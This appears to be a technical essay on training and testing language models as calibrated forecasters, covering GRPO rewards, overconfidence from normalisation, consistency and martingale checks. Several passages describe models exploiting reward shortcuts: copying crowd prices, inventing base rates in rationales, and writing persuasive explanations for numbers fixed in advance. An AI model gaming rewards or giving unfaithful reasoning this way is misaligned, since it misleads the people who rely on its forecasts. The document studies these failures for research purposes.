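Training might teach a model when to trust a base rate and when a new law has made it obsolete, which correcting its forecasts afterward can't do. Developers' stated aims for how models express uncertainty are general. In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and for the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Neither company explains in these documents how to weigh a base rate against the details of a case. A forecaster who says 15% every time can be perfectly calibrated if the events happen 15% of the time, so a developer who wants a model to combine both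 kinds of evidence in a principled way has to aim for more than calibration.

### Imitating forecasts that beat the crowd

*Fine-tuning* adjusts a model's internal numbers to make it more likely to write text like a set of examples. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to forecast. They had the model write rationales and forecasts for questions that had already resolved, then trained it on the ones whose forecasts had better Brier scores than the crowd's.

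Selecting winners like this tends to make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, the crowd forecasts 30%, and the model makes two forecasts, 20% and 40%. The 20% forecast beats the crowd whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70% of the time, and the 40% forecast beats it the other 30% of the time. The selected forecasts therefore average 26%, although the true chance is 30%. Halawi and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, but that also removes cases where the model had good reason to disagree strongly.

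### Rewarding forecasts once the outcome is known

Most newer projects use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries different answers and a program rewards the better ones. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For forecasting, it works like this:

1. The prompt contains a question that has already resolved, usually with news from before the forecast date.
2. The model makes several attempts, often between 4 and 16, each with a rationale and a probability.
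3. A program scores each probability against the outcome.
4. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. It then adjusts the model to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

The same reward applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt, so if a rationale cites an invented base rate but the forecast scores well, training also makes the model more likely to invent such figures.

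The reward should be a proper scoring rule. A reward for being on the right side of 50% would be the same for a forecast of 99% as for one of 51%, so it wouldn't discourage overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* and other work therefore use proper scores. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that adding a Brier score to a reward for correct answers improves both accuracy and calibration.

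A proper scoring rule gives the true probability the best score only on average. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 20% in one attempt and 5% in another.

| Outcome | Chance | Brier penalty for 20% | Brier penalty for 5% | Better attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | 5%, by 0.0375 |
| Yes | 20% | 0.6400 | 0.9025 | 20%, by 0.2625 |

The correct forecast scores better by 0.2 × 0.2625 − 0.8 × 0.0375 = 0.0225 on average, but on four questions out of five, training pushes the model towards the wrong one. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 110 questions like this. Distinguishing 20% from 15% by the same standard takes about 1,000.

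In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis released more widely in June 2026, Levy (2025) measured the effect of this noise with school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the program rewarded a small model for getting close to the right answer. In another, it treated the right answer as a percentage and drew a Yes or No with that probability, to imitate the outcome of a forecasting question. In a third, it rewarded only the format. After 512 problems, the model was right about 75% of the time in the first version, 65% in the second and 67.5% in the third, so it had learned nothing useful from the random outcomes.

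Levy also tried outcome rewards on real questions, giving the models a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia pages. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Training then gets stuck, because when every attempt at a question gives 50%, all the attempts earn the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

Using market prices as the target worked better. Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, added a short news summary to each, and rewarded models for matching the current price. If the price is 20%, a forecast of 20% now always earns a higher reward than one of 5%. The table shows the average log penalty, calculated as if the price were the true probability.

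| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | – |

Although all of these models are old, it is striking that the smallest one beat Claude and that size made no clear difference after training. Levy concludes that the short summaries limited what any model could do. The models may also have mostly learned the typical level of prices in the set. A score for a constant forecast would help settle this, but the thesis doesn't give one. Training on prices also doesn't reward a model for noticing where traders are wrong.

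Levy believes that outcome training gave weak results elsewhere because outcomes are noisy. Later projects successfully trained models on the outcomes of thousands of questions, so the failure in the thesis may be due to its small scale. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using a standard GRPO step that harms calibration.

### How normalising rewards causes overconfidence

That step divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This keeps updates at a similar size, which can make training more stable, but a proper score works only if it penalises large errors more than small ones. With the two attempts in the earlier example, division turns both the gap of 0.0375 and the gap of 0.2625 into +1 for the better-scoring attempt and −1 for the other. The 5% forecast then scores better four times out of five and loses no more when it is wrong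 than it gains when it is right, so training favours it.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that training favours when the groups are large. If the true probability is *p* and the model's attempts cluster closely around a forecast *f*, their formula reduces to roughly

favoured odds = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *f*/(1 − *f*)

A model that correctly forecasts 20% has odds of 1/4, and multiplying those odds by 1/4 gives odds of 1/16, or a probability of 6%. Training pushes the model towards 6%, and from there towards 1.5%.

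Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They made up 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability, and trained a minimal model that only picked a probability for each category. With normalisation, the model forecast 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above. The average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies was 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 without normalisation. A real language model, Qwen3-4B, had the same problem when it predicted the results of gene experiments, with a gap of 29 points with normalisation and 4 without. In both tests, normalisation barely changed the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only that share would have missed the miscalibration.

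In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions. With normalisation, 39% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 8% without it. The normalised model gave a probability of exactly 0 that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with President Macron. On rare events, this overuse of extreme probabilities can look like respect for base rates, because it lowers most forecasts.

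The choice of score also affects what a model learns about rare events. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, found training more stable with the Brier score than the log score. But the Brier score barely penalizes small errors on rare events, so a model trained on it gets very little reward for learning small base rates precisely.

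### What outcome training has achieved

Lightning Rod Labs, which developed Foresight-32B, generates its training questions automatically. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program writes questions from news published before a cutoff date, and a separate language model determines the answers from later news. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions, with the log score as the reward.

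Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 generated questions. Research agents first gather information on each question. The model then describes several scenarios for when the event might next happen, with a weight and a spread of dates for each, and a program uses them to calculate the probability that the event happens by the deadline. This design gives causal scenarios a clear role. It also keeps forecasts for different time windows consistent if they come from the same set of scenarios.

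The table compares these projects before and after training. Lower scores are better in the first two rows, and higher scores are better in the last. The last row uses a Metaculus version of the log score, where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Project | Test questions | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price: 0.151 |
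| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Always 50%: 0.250 |
| Mantic | A Metaculus bot tournament, spring 2025 | 38.6 | 45.8 | Always 18.8%: 22.3 |

These are large gains, but the untrained models were weak. Qwen3-32B did no better than always predicting 50%. The 0.190 in the first row also comes from combining seven attempts. Mantic's trained model slightly outscored the best general models in its test, which included Gemini 3 Pro, but newer models have since replaced those. When Mantic trained the same model without the research and the scenario tool, it gained 3 points instead of 7.

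Lightning Rod also enters its models in ForecastBench. In Murphy's comparison, Foresight-32B scored slightly below the baseline that submits crowd prices and base rates. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reported in July that a later model, Foresight-v3, which runs on a single graphics processor, ranked fourth with an overall Brier Index of 67.7, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters. Models in that ranking are given crowd prices, so the result doesn't show how much the training contributed.

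The 2025 paper also simulated a one-share bet on every question to test whether the trained model's forecasts contained information missing from market prices. The model made $52, and OpenAI's o1, which had no forecasting training, made $39. If the questions were independent, luck alone would typically produce a gain or loss of about $14, so both profits look too large to be luck alone, but the difference between them could easily be chance. The simulation also lacks an obvious control, a trader who always bets on No. Such a trader could have made money without reading the questions if Polymarket prices were slightly too high in that period.

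### Practice in a replayed past

These projects mostly train the model on articles that another program has chosen. Forecast-Dojo instead lets an agent do its own research. It replays resolved Polymarket events on several dates. On each date, the agent can search an archive of 18.8 million news articles, but only those published by then. The agent can also run code, for example to calculate a base rate, but it can't see the outcome or the market price.

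Its creators collected research sessions from a large Qwen3 model on 1,028 events and fine-tuned a smaller one to imitate them. On 230 later events, the smaller model searched or used other tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4, and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. (Most of these questions have more than two possible answers, so the score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.) Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the trained model. On the yes-or-no questions, the trained model scored 0.539, worse than the 0.5 for always saying 50%. Imitation removed some terrible forecasts, but it didn't make the model a good forecaster.

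Ye and colleagues then applied outcome rewards to the same training events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from 2025, and scored its forecast on every date.

| System, tested on the same 230 events | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 |
| The same with Murphy's belief-state design, untrained | 0.671 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 |
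| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 |
| Market price | 0.498 |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it improved the score by 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 in the last three days. This may be because a model that sees the same question at different times can learn how much weight to give news at each stage. But the model also had nearly four times as many different situations to learn from. More than half of the total improvement came from Murphy's design, without any training.

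A live environment avoids leakage because nobody knows the answers yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) gives a model open questions, lets it search for evidence, and rewards it after the events resolve. The paper reports training a model this way for eight days in a row. Having to wait for events to resolve rules out long-range questions unless the developer can accept a long delay.

### Training on known probabilities

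Developers can avoid the noise in outcomes by training a model on the right answer, if they can calculate it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a task where this is possible. Over five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which flight the user preferred. An ideal assistant starts with a probability for every possible set of preferences, such as caring a lot about price and a little about stops, and updates them by Bayes' rule after each choice. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another on the flights the user preferred.

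The ideal assistant's answers are useful for training even when they are wrong, because they show which flight the evidence supports. After one or two rounds, this is often not the flight the user wants, so a model trained on the user's choices has to produce answers that the evidence doesn't support.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, found that the copy trained on the ideal assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on true answers. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the first copy was trained to agree with the ideal assistant. A more telling difference is that the first copy's uncertainty about its recommendations tracked the ideal assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, against 0.30 for the other copy. The researchers could also read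 more accurate estimates of the user's preferences from the first copy's internal activity. When they moved those estimates into the other copy, its recommendations improved, but not to the first copy's level.

This method teaches principled ways of combining evidence more directly than any other training method. But the flight task supplies the possible preferences and the rules for updating, so a model can practise combining evidence without choosing a reference class or judging how common scandal reports are. For real events, there is no ideal assistant for the model to imitate. A developer could get closer by using simulated worlds like those of Lee and colleagues, where replays reveal the true probability of each event, and varying the base rates and causes separately.

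*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of rewarding a model during training, using tasks with known probabilities. In one task, an 8-billion-parameter model reads a weather report, states the probability of hail, and decides whether to issue a warning, given the losses from false alarms and missed storms. When the researchers rewarded only good decisions, the decisions improved a lot but the stated probabilities barely did. Much of the improvement disappeared when the model had to state its probability before deciding, apparently because it had learned to decide directly from the weather report without relying on a probability. Rewarding accurate probabilities on half the examples and good decisions on the other half improved both.

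### The reward pays for the number

Outcome training on real questions has the same weakness at an earlier step. The reward depends on the final probability, not on the base rate and causal reasoning that should produce it, so training can reinforce any habit that improves the probability.

One such habit is learning how often questions resolve Yes. In the tournament before Mantic's test, 18.8% of similar questions did. A forecaster who gave that probability for every question in the test would have scored 22.3, almost half of the trained model's 45.8. The untrained model already scored 38.6, so its forecasts drew on more than this share, but the scores don't show how much of the 7-point gain from training came from better judgement of individual cases.

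The Metaculus result for Qwen3-32B raises the same doubt. If about 30% of those questions resolved Yes, as is typical on Metaculus, always saying 30% would have scored 0.21. Learning this base rate alone could have taken the model from 0.247 to 0.21, more than half of its improvement. The trained model did better than 0.21, so it must have learned something else or kept some skill that poor calibration had hidden. To measure the effect of calibration, the developer could fit a Platt correction to the untrained model on the same training questions and see how much of the trained model's advantage remains.

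Ye and colleagues' experiment separates the sources of improvement better than the other experiments do. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had each found, then gave both sets to both models without letting either model search.

| What changed | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Better articles, same model reading them | 0.014 to 0.016 |
| Trained model instead of untrained, same articles | 0.058 to 0.060 |
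| Trained model instead of untrained, no articles | 0.035 |

The better articles also helped GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 0.011 and 0.012, so the trained model had learned to search. But it was already 0.035 better when it saw only the question. That gain could come from better base rates, less confidence in general, or habits that suit Polymarket questions, but not from reading the news well. Only the remaining 0.023 to 0.025 is evidence that the model draws better conclusions from what it reads.

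Copying prices is an even easier habit to learn. If the prompt contains a crowd price, forecasts near it will usually score better than forecasts far from it. Training will then reinforce staying close to the price, which doesn't teach the model to weigh the evidence behind it.

Generated questions can create another shortcut by giving away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated questions from news articles and found that over 40% of their selected questions contained the answer, even though the prompt prohibited it. A model trained on the uncorrected questions forecast worse than it had before training.

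### Changing the questions

With GRPO, changing the questions so that shortcuts get less reward is more effective than rewarding a model only for beating the base rate or the crowd, which makes no difference. The crowd's score on a question is the same for every attempt, so subtracting it changes all the rewards equally, and that change cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average reward.

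Training on a varied mix of questions helps a model learn more than the overall share of events that happen. Suppose the events happen in 5% of one half of the questions and 55% of the other half. A model that always forecasts 30% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, while one that forecasts 5% for the first half and 55% for the second gets a better (lower) score of 0.1475. This improvement rewards the model for recognising reference classes. To reward causal reasoning as well, the training set needs questions from the same class that turn out differently for reasons a forecaster could find in the news.

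Choosing questions by their outcome is a risky way to get variety. If a developer discards No questions until half of those left resolve Yes, the model learns false base rates. If 30% of questions normally resolve Yes, a model calibrated on the balanced set will overstate the odds of every event by a factor of 7/3, and will forecast 21% for an event with a 10% chance. Forecast-Dojo has a subtler problem. To avoid trivial questions, it leaves out events whose actual outcome the market already considered nearly certain. That removes the many cases where the favourite won but keeps the rare upsets, so a model trained on the rest may learn that upsets are common.

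A safer approach is to ask each question in both directions, such as whether a minister will leave and whether she will stay. Exactly half the answers are then Yes, and the events keep their true frequencies. A model can't gain by answering No regardless of the wording, but it can still learn that the status quo usually continues, which is a real base rate.

Chandak and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions almost entirely. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, on about 50,000 questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model answers with a name and a probability. A model that reasons badly still has about an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, but it rarely guesses the right name, so the reward is less likely to reinforce bad reasoning.

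Open-ended questions need a different reward. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. That version gives a score of 0 to any answer with zero confidence. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, giving that guess with 5% confidence scores an average of only 0.0025. Chandak and colleagues added a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, which raises the average to 0.0525. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so it doesn't reward exaggerated confidence. With the bonus, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and both accuracy and the Brier score improved.

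Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and a mixture of the two types worked best. Skills learned from supplied articles also may not carry over to an agent that searches. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with this method, its tool calls per forecast fell from 12.4 to 8.3, and its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo rose from 0.731 to 0.765. The increase could be chance, but training clearly didn't improve the score.

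Withholding market prices, as Forecast-Dojo does, removes the easiest shortcut, but prices also appear in news. Of Levy's 1,024 news summaries, 8 contained the current market price or a figure close to it and another 10 contained an outdated price, so the developer needs to filter the articles too. But a model trained entirely without prices won't learn how to use them. A reasonable compromise is to include the price in only some training prompts and score the two groups separately.

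### Rewarding consistency and reasoning

A developer can also reward forecasts that are consistent with each other. The probabilities that the minister leaves and that she stays should add up to 100%, and the chance that she leaves and the government falls can't exceed the chance that she leaves. A program can check forecasts against these rules without knowing the outcome, so the feedback is immediate and doesn't depend on luck.

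Training on outcomes improves consistency unevenly. *OpenForecaster*, a post by the model's developers, lists how the model's violations of each consistency rule changed after training, using long-range questions. By one measure, violations fell by 75% for events joined by "and" and by 33% for paraphrases, but rose by 46% for a question and its opposite. (The overall improvement on this measure is 15% in the post and 44% in the paper.) Directly rewarding consistency on opposites might correct that increase, but only alongside a proper score, because a model can be perfectly consistent by answering 50% to both versions of every question.

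Rewards for reasoning are harder to design. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which of two research ideas would work better. When rewarded only for the right answer and the right format, the model learned to earn the reward with incomplete reasoning. Its developers therefore first fine-tuned it on examples to teach it what the paper calls a "style" of scientific argument. A model that has learned this style may still not base its answer on the argument it writes.

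The 2025 Polymarket project similarly used a reward that penalised missing explanations and gave a bonus for good ones. That may keep the output readable, but a model can earn the bonus by writing a persuasive explanation for a number it would have given anyway. Sarfati and colleagues found signs of this in a forecasting model whose answer was mostly settled before the reasoning began. Rewarding explanations that mention a base rate would probably make a model mention base rates more often, but not necessarily rely on them more in its forecasts.

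Checking the arithmetic isn't enough either. Suppose the reward requires the final odds to equal the starting odds times the stated likelihood ratios. A model that starts at 17% for the finance minister can settle on 60% first, then work backward to a likelihood ratio of 7.3. The calculation would be correct even though the ratio wasn't based on the evidence.

A better approach is to reward steps that a program can check independently. If the model lists 20 coalition crises and counts 6 in which the minister left, the program can look up each case and verify the count. If two articles share a source, the program can check whether the model traced them to it. In a simulation, the program can compare the model's starting probability and each update with the true values. This extends Sun and colleagues' reward for accurate probabilities to the steps before the final answer. Even a model that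 gets every step right might not use those steps in its forecast, so the developer still has to change the evidence and check whether the forecast changes.

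## Testing whether a model really combines them

The simplest test is to change only the base rate stated in the prompt. Suppose the prompt states that 5% of finance ministers leave office in any 90-day window, and that scandal reports are five times as common in windows that end in a departure as in windows that don't. The correct forecast for a minister with a scandal report is then 21%. If the base rate is changed to 20%, the forecast should rise to 56%. A model that forecasts 30% both times isn't using the base rate, and one that forecasts 5% and then 20% isn't using the scandal report.

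The developer should also vary the evidence while holding the base rate at 5%. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20, the forecast should rise to 51%. If the ratio is 1, the forecast should stay at 5%, however vivid the report is.

The best models pass this test when the prompt contains every number. The prompts in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave the contents of some urns, the starting probability and the colour of a chip, and nine of ten model configurations combined these correctly to within rounding. Shao and colleagues found much the same when the prompt stated reliabilities. A harder version replaces the stated base rate with a list of past cases to count, and the stated ratio with news articles. A model that passes only the easier version can do the arithmetic but can't find or judge the inputs.

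Models can fail even with a tidy record. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave three models a record of 64 coin tosses and then 16 new ones, and asked them for the chance of heads on the next toss. A correct estimate gives the old record a weight of 0.78 and the new tosses 0.20. The models gave the old record only 0.50 to 0.65 and the new tosses 0.32 to 0.38, which is a mild form of base-rate neglect.

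### Estimating the two weights

A few pairs show whether a model responds to the base rate and the evidence. To measure how strongly it responds to each, the developer can run many combinations, such as base rates of 2%, 5%, 20% and 50% with likelihood ratios of 0.2, 1, 5 and 20, and fit a regression:

log-odds of forecast = *c* + *β* × log-odds of base rate + *γ* × ln(likelihood ratio)

The method comes from a 1980 model by the economist David Grether. If the language model follows Bayes' rule, *β* and *γ* are both 1 and *c* is 0. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) explains that a forecaster neglects the base rate if its weight is below 1 and relies on it too much if the weight is above 1. The table shows forecasts for the scandal example under different weights, with *c* at 0.

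| Weight on base rate (*β*) | Weight on evidence (*γ*) | Forecast, 5% base rate | Forecast, 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 53% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 11% | 36% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12% | 58% |

People's weights can be far from those in the first row. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants' average weights were 0.68 on the prior and 2.20 on the evidence. Someone with those weights would answer 82% when the right answer is 21%.

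The regression needs separate weights for the prior and the evidence. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) added the logarithms of the prior and the evidence and estimated a single slope of 1.16 for the sum. A model that underweights the prior and overweights the evidence could produce the same slope, even though it looks close to the correct value of 1.

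In the last row of the table, the balance is right but every forecast is too extreme. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives a reason to check for this. Models judged whether an AI had written a text, and the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds by 16. Models that had gone through *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, gave more extreme odds in response to both the texts and the base rate. So a model that reacts strongly to the base rate may just be exaggerating everything. To separate the two problems, we can use the ratio of *β* to *γ* to check the balance and their size to check for exaggeration.

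An average weight can also fail to match any individual answer. When *Same Answer, Different Future* asked for an expected count instead of the next toss, 36% of one model's answers and 74% of another's repeated the stated proportion and ignored the new tosses, while the rest followed several other rules. Changing the wording to ask about the next toss instead of the expected count cut the weight on a stated rate by factors of 4.4 and 1.9 in two models. A developer should therefore plot the individual answers and test several wordings, including the one that will be used in practice.

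Two additions make the test more demanding. The first presents the same two pieces of evidence in both orders, which should produce the same forecast. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models acting as jurors discounted weak later evidence that contradicted a strong earlier signal, and that asking for Bayesian updating didn't remove their errors. The second addition compares forecasts made from one piece of evidence with forecasts made from two. In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) had models forecast the economy while playing households and company heads, and the models gave each signal less weight when another was present. That is right only if the signals overlap, so the prompts should include both overlapping and independent signals.

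### Consistency checks

For most real questions nobody knows the correct base rate or likelihood ratio, but some forecasts can't all be right at once. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten rules of this kind. The simplest is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The most useful one here concerns evidence:

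P(leaves) = P(leaves, given a scandal) × P(scandal) + P(leaves, given no scandal) × P(no scandal)

In the earlier example, scandal reports appeared in 9.5% of windows. The minister left in 20% of those windows and 3.2% of the others, for an overall rate of 4.8%. A model that estimates 4.8% overall, 20% with scandal reports and still 4.8% without them fails the test, because its last two estimates imply an overall rate of 6.2%.

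Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from the forecasts. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite score about 0.01, the threshold for a failure. Forecasts of 1% and 89% also miss a total of 100% by ten points but score nearly six times as much, so the measure is more sensitive to errors on rare events. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, failed the evidence rule on 47% of question sets drawn from forecasting platforms and the rule about opposites on 58%.

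Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges, each in a separate session. One model gave 40% and 38% to two adjacent ranges but 82% to the two combined. A bettor exploiting such inconsistencies could make a guaranteed profit per dollar staked of 0.2 cents against gpt-oss-120b and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. For Mistral Small 3.2, at least one forecast would have to move by 20 percentage points to make the set consistent.

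In their experiments on gpt-oss-120b, the prompt always contained the last 60 daily returns. Adding the share of those days that fell in each range made the forecasts more consistent. Telling the model to count the days itself, start from those shares and then apply judgment made the forecasts much less consistent, and so did adding a news headline. This is probably because each session made its own adjustment without access to the others. A harness can avoid this by computing the base rates in code and applying one adjustment to all the related questions.

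More consistent models tend to be more accurate. Across the 15 models, the rankings on consistency and Brier score had a correlation of 0.91, although the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The link also varies by rule. In Paleka and colleagues' tests on platform questions, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 for violations of the rule for conditional probabilities, but only 0.20 for violations of the evidence rule. Better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

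Passing consistency checks doesn't prove that a model is accurate. Always saying 50% satisfies several of the rules, and someone who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is consistent. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions, and it became more consistent on the rules it corrected for but not reliably more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) explains how a correction can make a forecast worse. If a model gives 15% for a departure within 30 days and 10% for one within 90, setting both to 12.5% removes the contradiction but makes whichever forecast was right less accurate. The harness needs to check the evidence behind each forecast.

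### Whether revisions are predictable

Another check is to track the forecasts for one event over time. A forecaster who says 20% today and expects to say 30% next week should say 30% now. Revisions should therefore average zero, and earlier forecasts shouldn't predict their direction. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) shows that successive ideal forecasts of a single outcome have this property, which makes them a *martingale*.

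Revisions can average zero even when most forecasts fall. Suppose a minister has a 4.8% chance of leaving office within 90 days. If she is still there after 60 days, her chance of leaving in the remaining 30 is 1.6%. The forecast falls in about 97% of such cases, but in the other 3% she leaves and it jumps to 100%, so the average revision is zero. An evaluator who drops questions once they have resolved will see a downward drift and wrongly fail the model.

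With forecasts from several dates, the evaluator can regress each revision on the one before it. The model passes if the slope is zero. A positive slope means that the model updates too slowly, since each revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction. A negative slope suggests that it overreacts and then reverses, as a model should if it neglects the base rate whenever news arrives. Random variation between attempts also produces a negative slope, because a forecast that is high by chance will probably be lower next time. Averaging many attempts at each date reduces this problem.

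A related test compares how far the forecasts move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a starting forecast of 20%, the squared changes in the forecast, up to and including the final move to the outcome, should add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average. A path of 20%, 50%, 20% and 0% adds up to 0.22. A single path proves nothing, but an average well above 0.16 shows that the model changes its forecasts without good reason.

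*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models' reasoning by regressing the change in a model's belief on its starting belief. On forecasting questions with step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive for all 18 combinations of model and prompt, averaging 0.037. A model that starts at 80% would therefore revise upwards by about 2 percentage points more at each step than one that starts at 20%, as if reasoning mostly strengthened the first impression. In debates between two copies of a model, no slope on these questions differed significantly from zero.

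Those results have limits. The six models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are old. The models received no new evidence while reasoning, and GPT-4o inferred their beliefs from the text. If models write tentatively at first and firmly at the end, the change in tone alone could look like a strengthening belief. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite problem in biochemical search tasks, where models mostly overwrote their prior beliefs at the first update.

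The martingale test can detect a model that handles news badly, but not one that ignores news entirely. A forecaster who gives the correct base rate and never updates on news passes the test, because the forecast doesn't change until the outcome is known and the outcomes average out to the base rate.

### Simulated worlds

Real events happen only once, so an evaluator can't tell whether 20% was the right forecast. ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues' benchmark of two games and an epidemic, avoids this problem by replaying each simulated world 1,000 times from the same point. If the true probability is 2%, 1,000 replays measure it to within about 0.9 percentage points.

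The replays give the true probability *p*, so Lee and colleagues can remove luck from the score. They score most yes-or-no questions with (*f* − *p*)², which they call the excess Brier score. They can also find as many rare events as they need.

The FreeCiv results, from the game with five civilizations, separate poor starting probabilities from poor updating, two errors that a real leaderboard would mix together. After the models learned a new fact, their average excess score was 0.119. A forecaster who started with the true probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015, so the models' main problem was their starting probabilities rather than imperfect updating. Even the base rate from other games, with no update, scored 0.064 and beat every model.

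The updates improved forecasts slightly on most questions, by 0.006 on average, but made them worse by 0.053 when the fact and the event came from the same data series. Only 7 of the 24 models gained from updating overall.

Scores on ForecastBench-Sim closely follow models' general ability. They have a correlation of 0.86 with a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The correlation is 0.90 with Metaculus's model ranking but only 0.37 with ForecastBench, where models can copy crowd prices. After adjustment for general capability, none of the correlations with other forecasting benchmarks is clearly different from zero, so the simulations may not measure a separate forecasting skill. They still help identify which part of a forecast went wrong. One limitation is that models may know these games from their training data.

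### Learning a fact and bringing it about

Causal reasoning should distinguish between learning that something happened and making it happen. Suppose ministers cancel a foreign trip before 30% of departures from office but in only 5% of other periods (both figures are invented). Learning that a minister has cancelled a trip raises her chance of leaving office from 4.8% to 23%, because she may have cancelled it in preparation for leaving. If an airline strike cancels the trip, the chance should stay at 4.8%. A model passes if it gives both answers. If it gives 23% in both cases, it is treating the cancellation as a cause of her leaving rather than a sign of it.

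Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer can be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and might also persist. Suppose the 2026 economy has a 30% chance of being bad, and the Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 50% if it isn't. Whoever wins, the 2027 economy is bad 60% of the time after a bad year and 10% after a good one. The chance of a bad 2027 economy is then 30% if the Democrats win and 17% if they lose. If something unrelated to the economy decided the election, the chance would be 25% either way.

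The difference comes from how one weights the background conditions *z*, here a good or bad economy in 2026:

P(Y, given that we learn X) = Σ P(Y | X, *z*) × P(*z* | X)

P(Y, if X is brought about) = Σ P(Y | X, *z*) × P(*z*)

A model that learns from past records will tend to give the first answer. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) proves that even a perfect predictor trained on such records answers what-if questions with associations, unless its inputs account for the common causes of the action and the outcome. The paper covers models for numerical series, but its argument doesn't depend on the type of model. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) adds that the two answers are the same when nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome.

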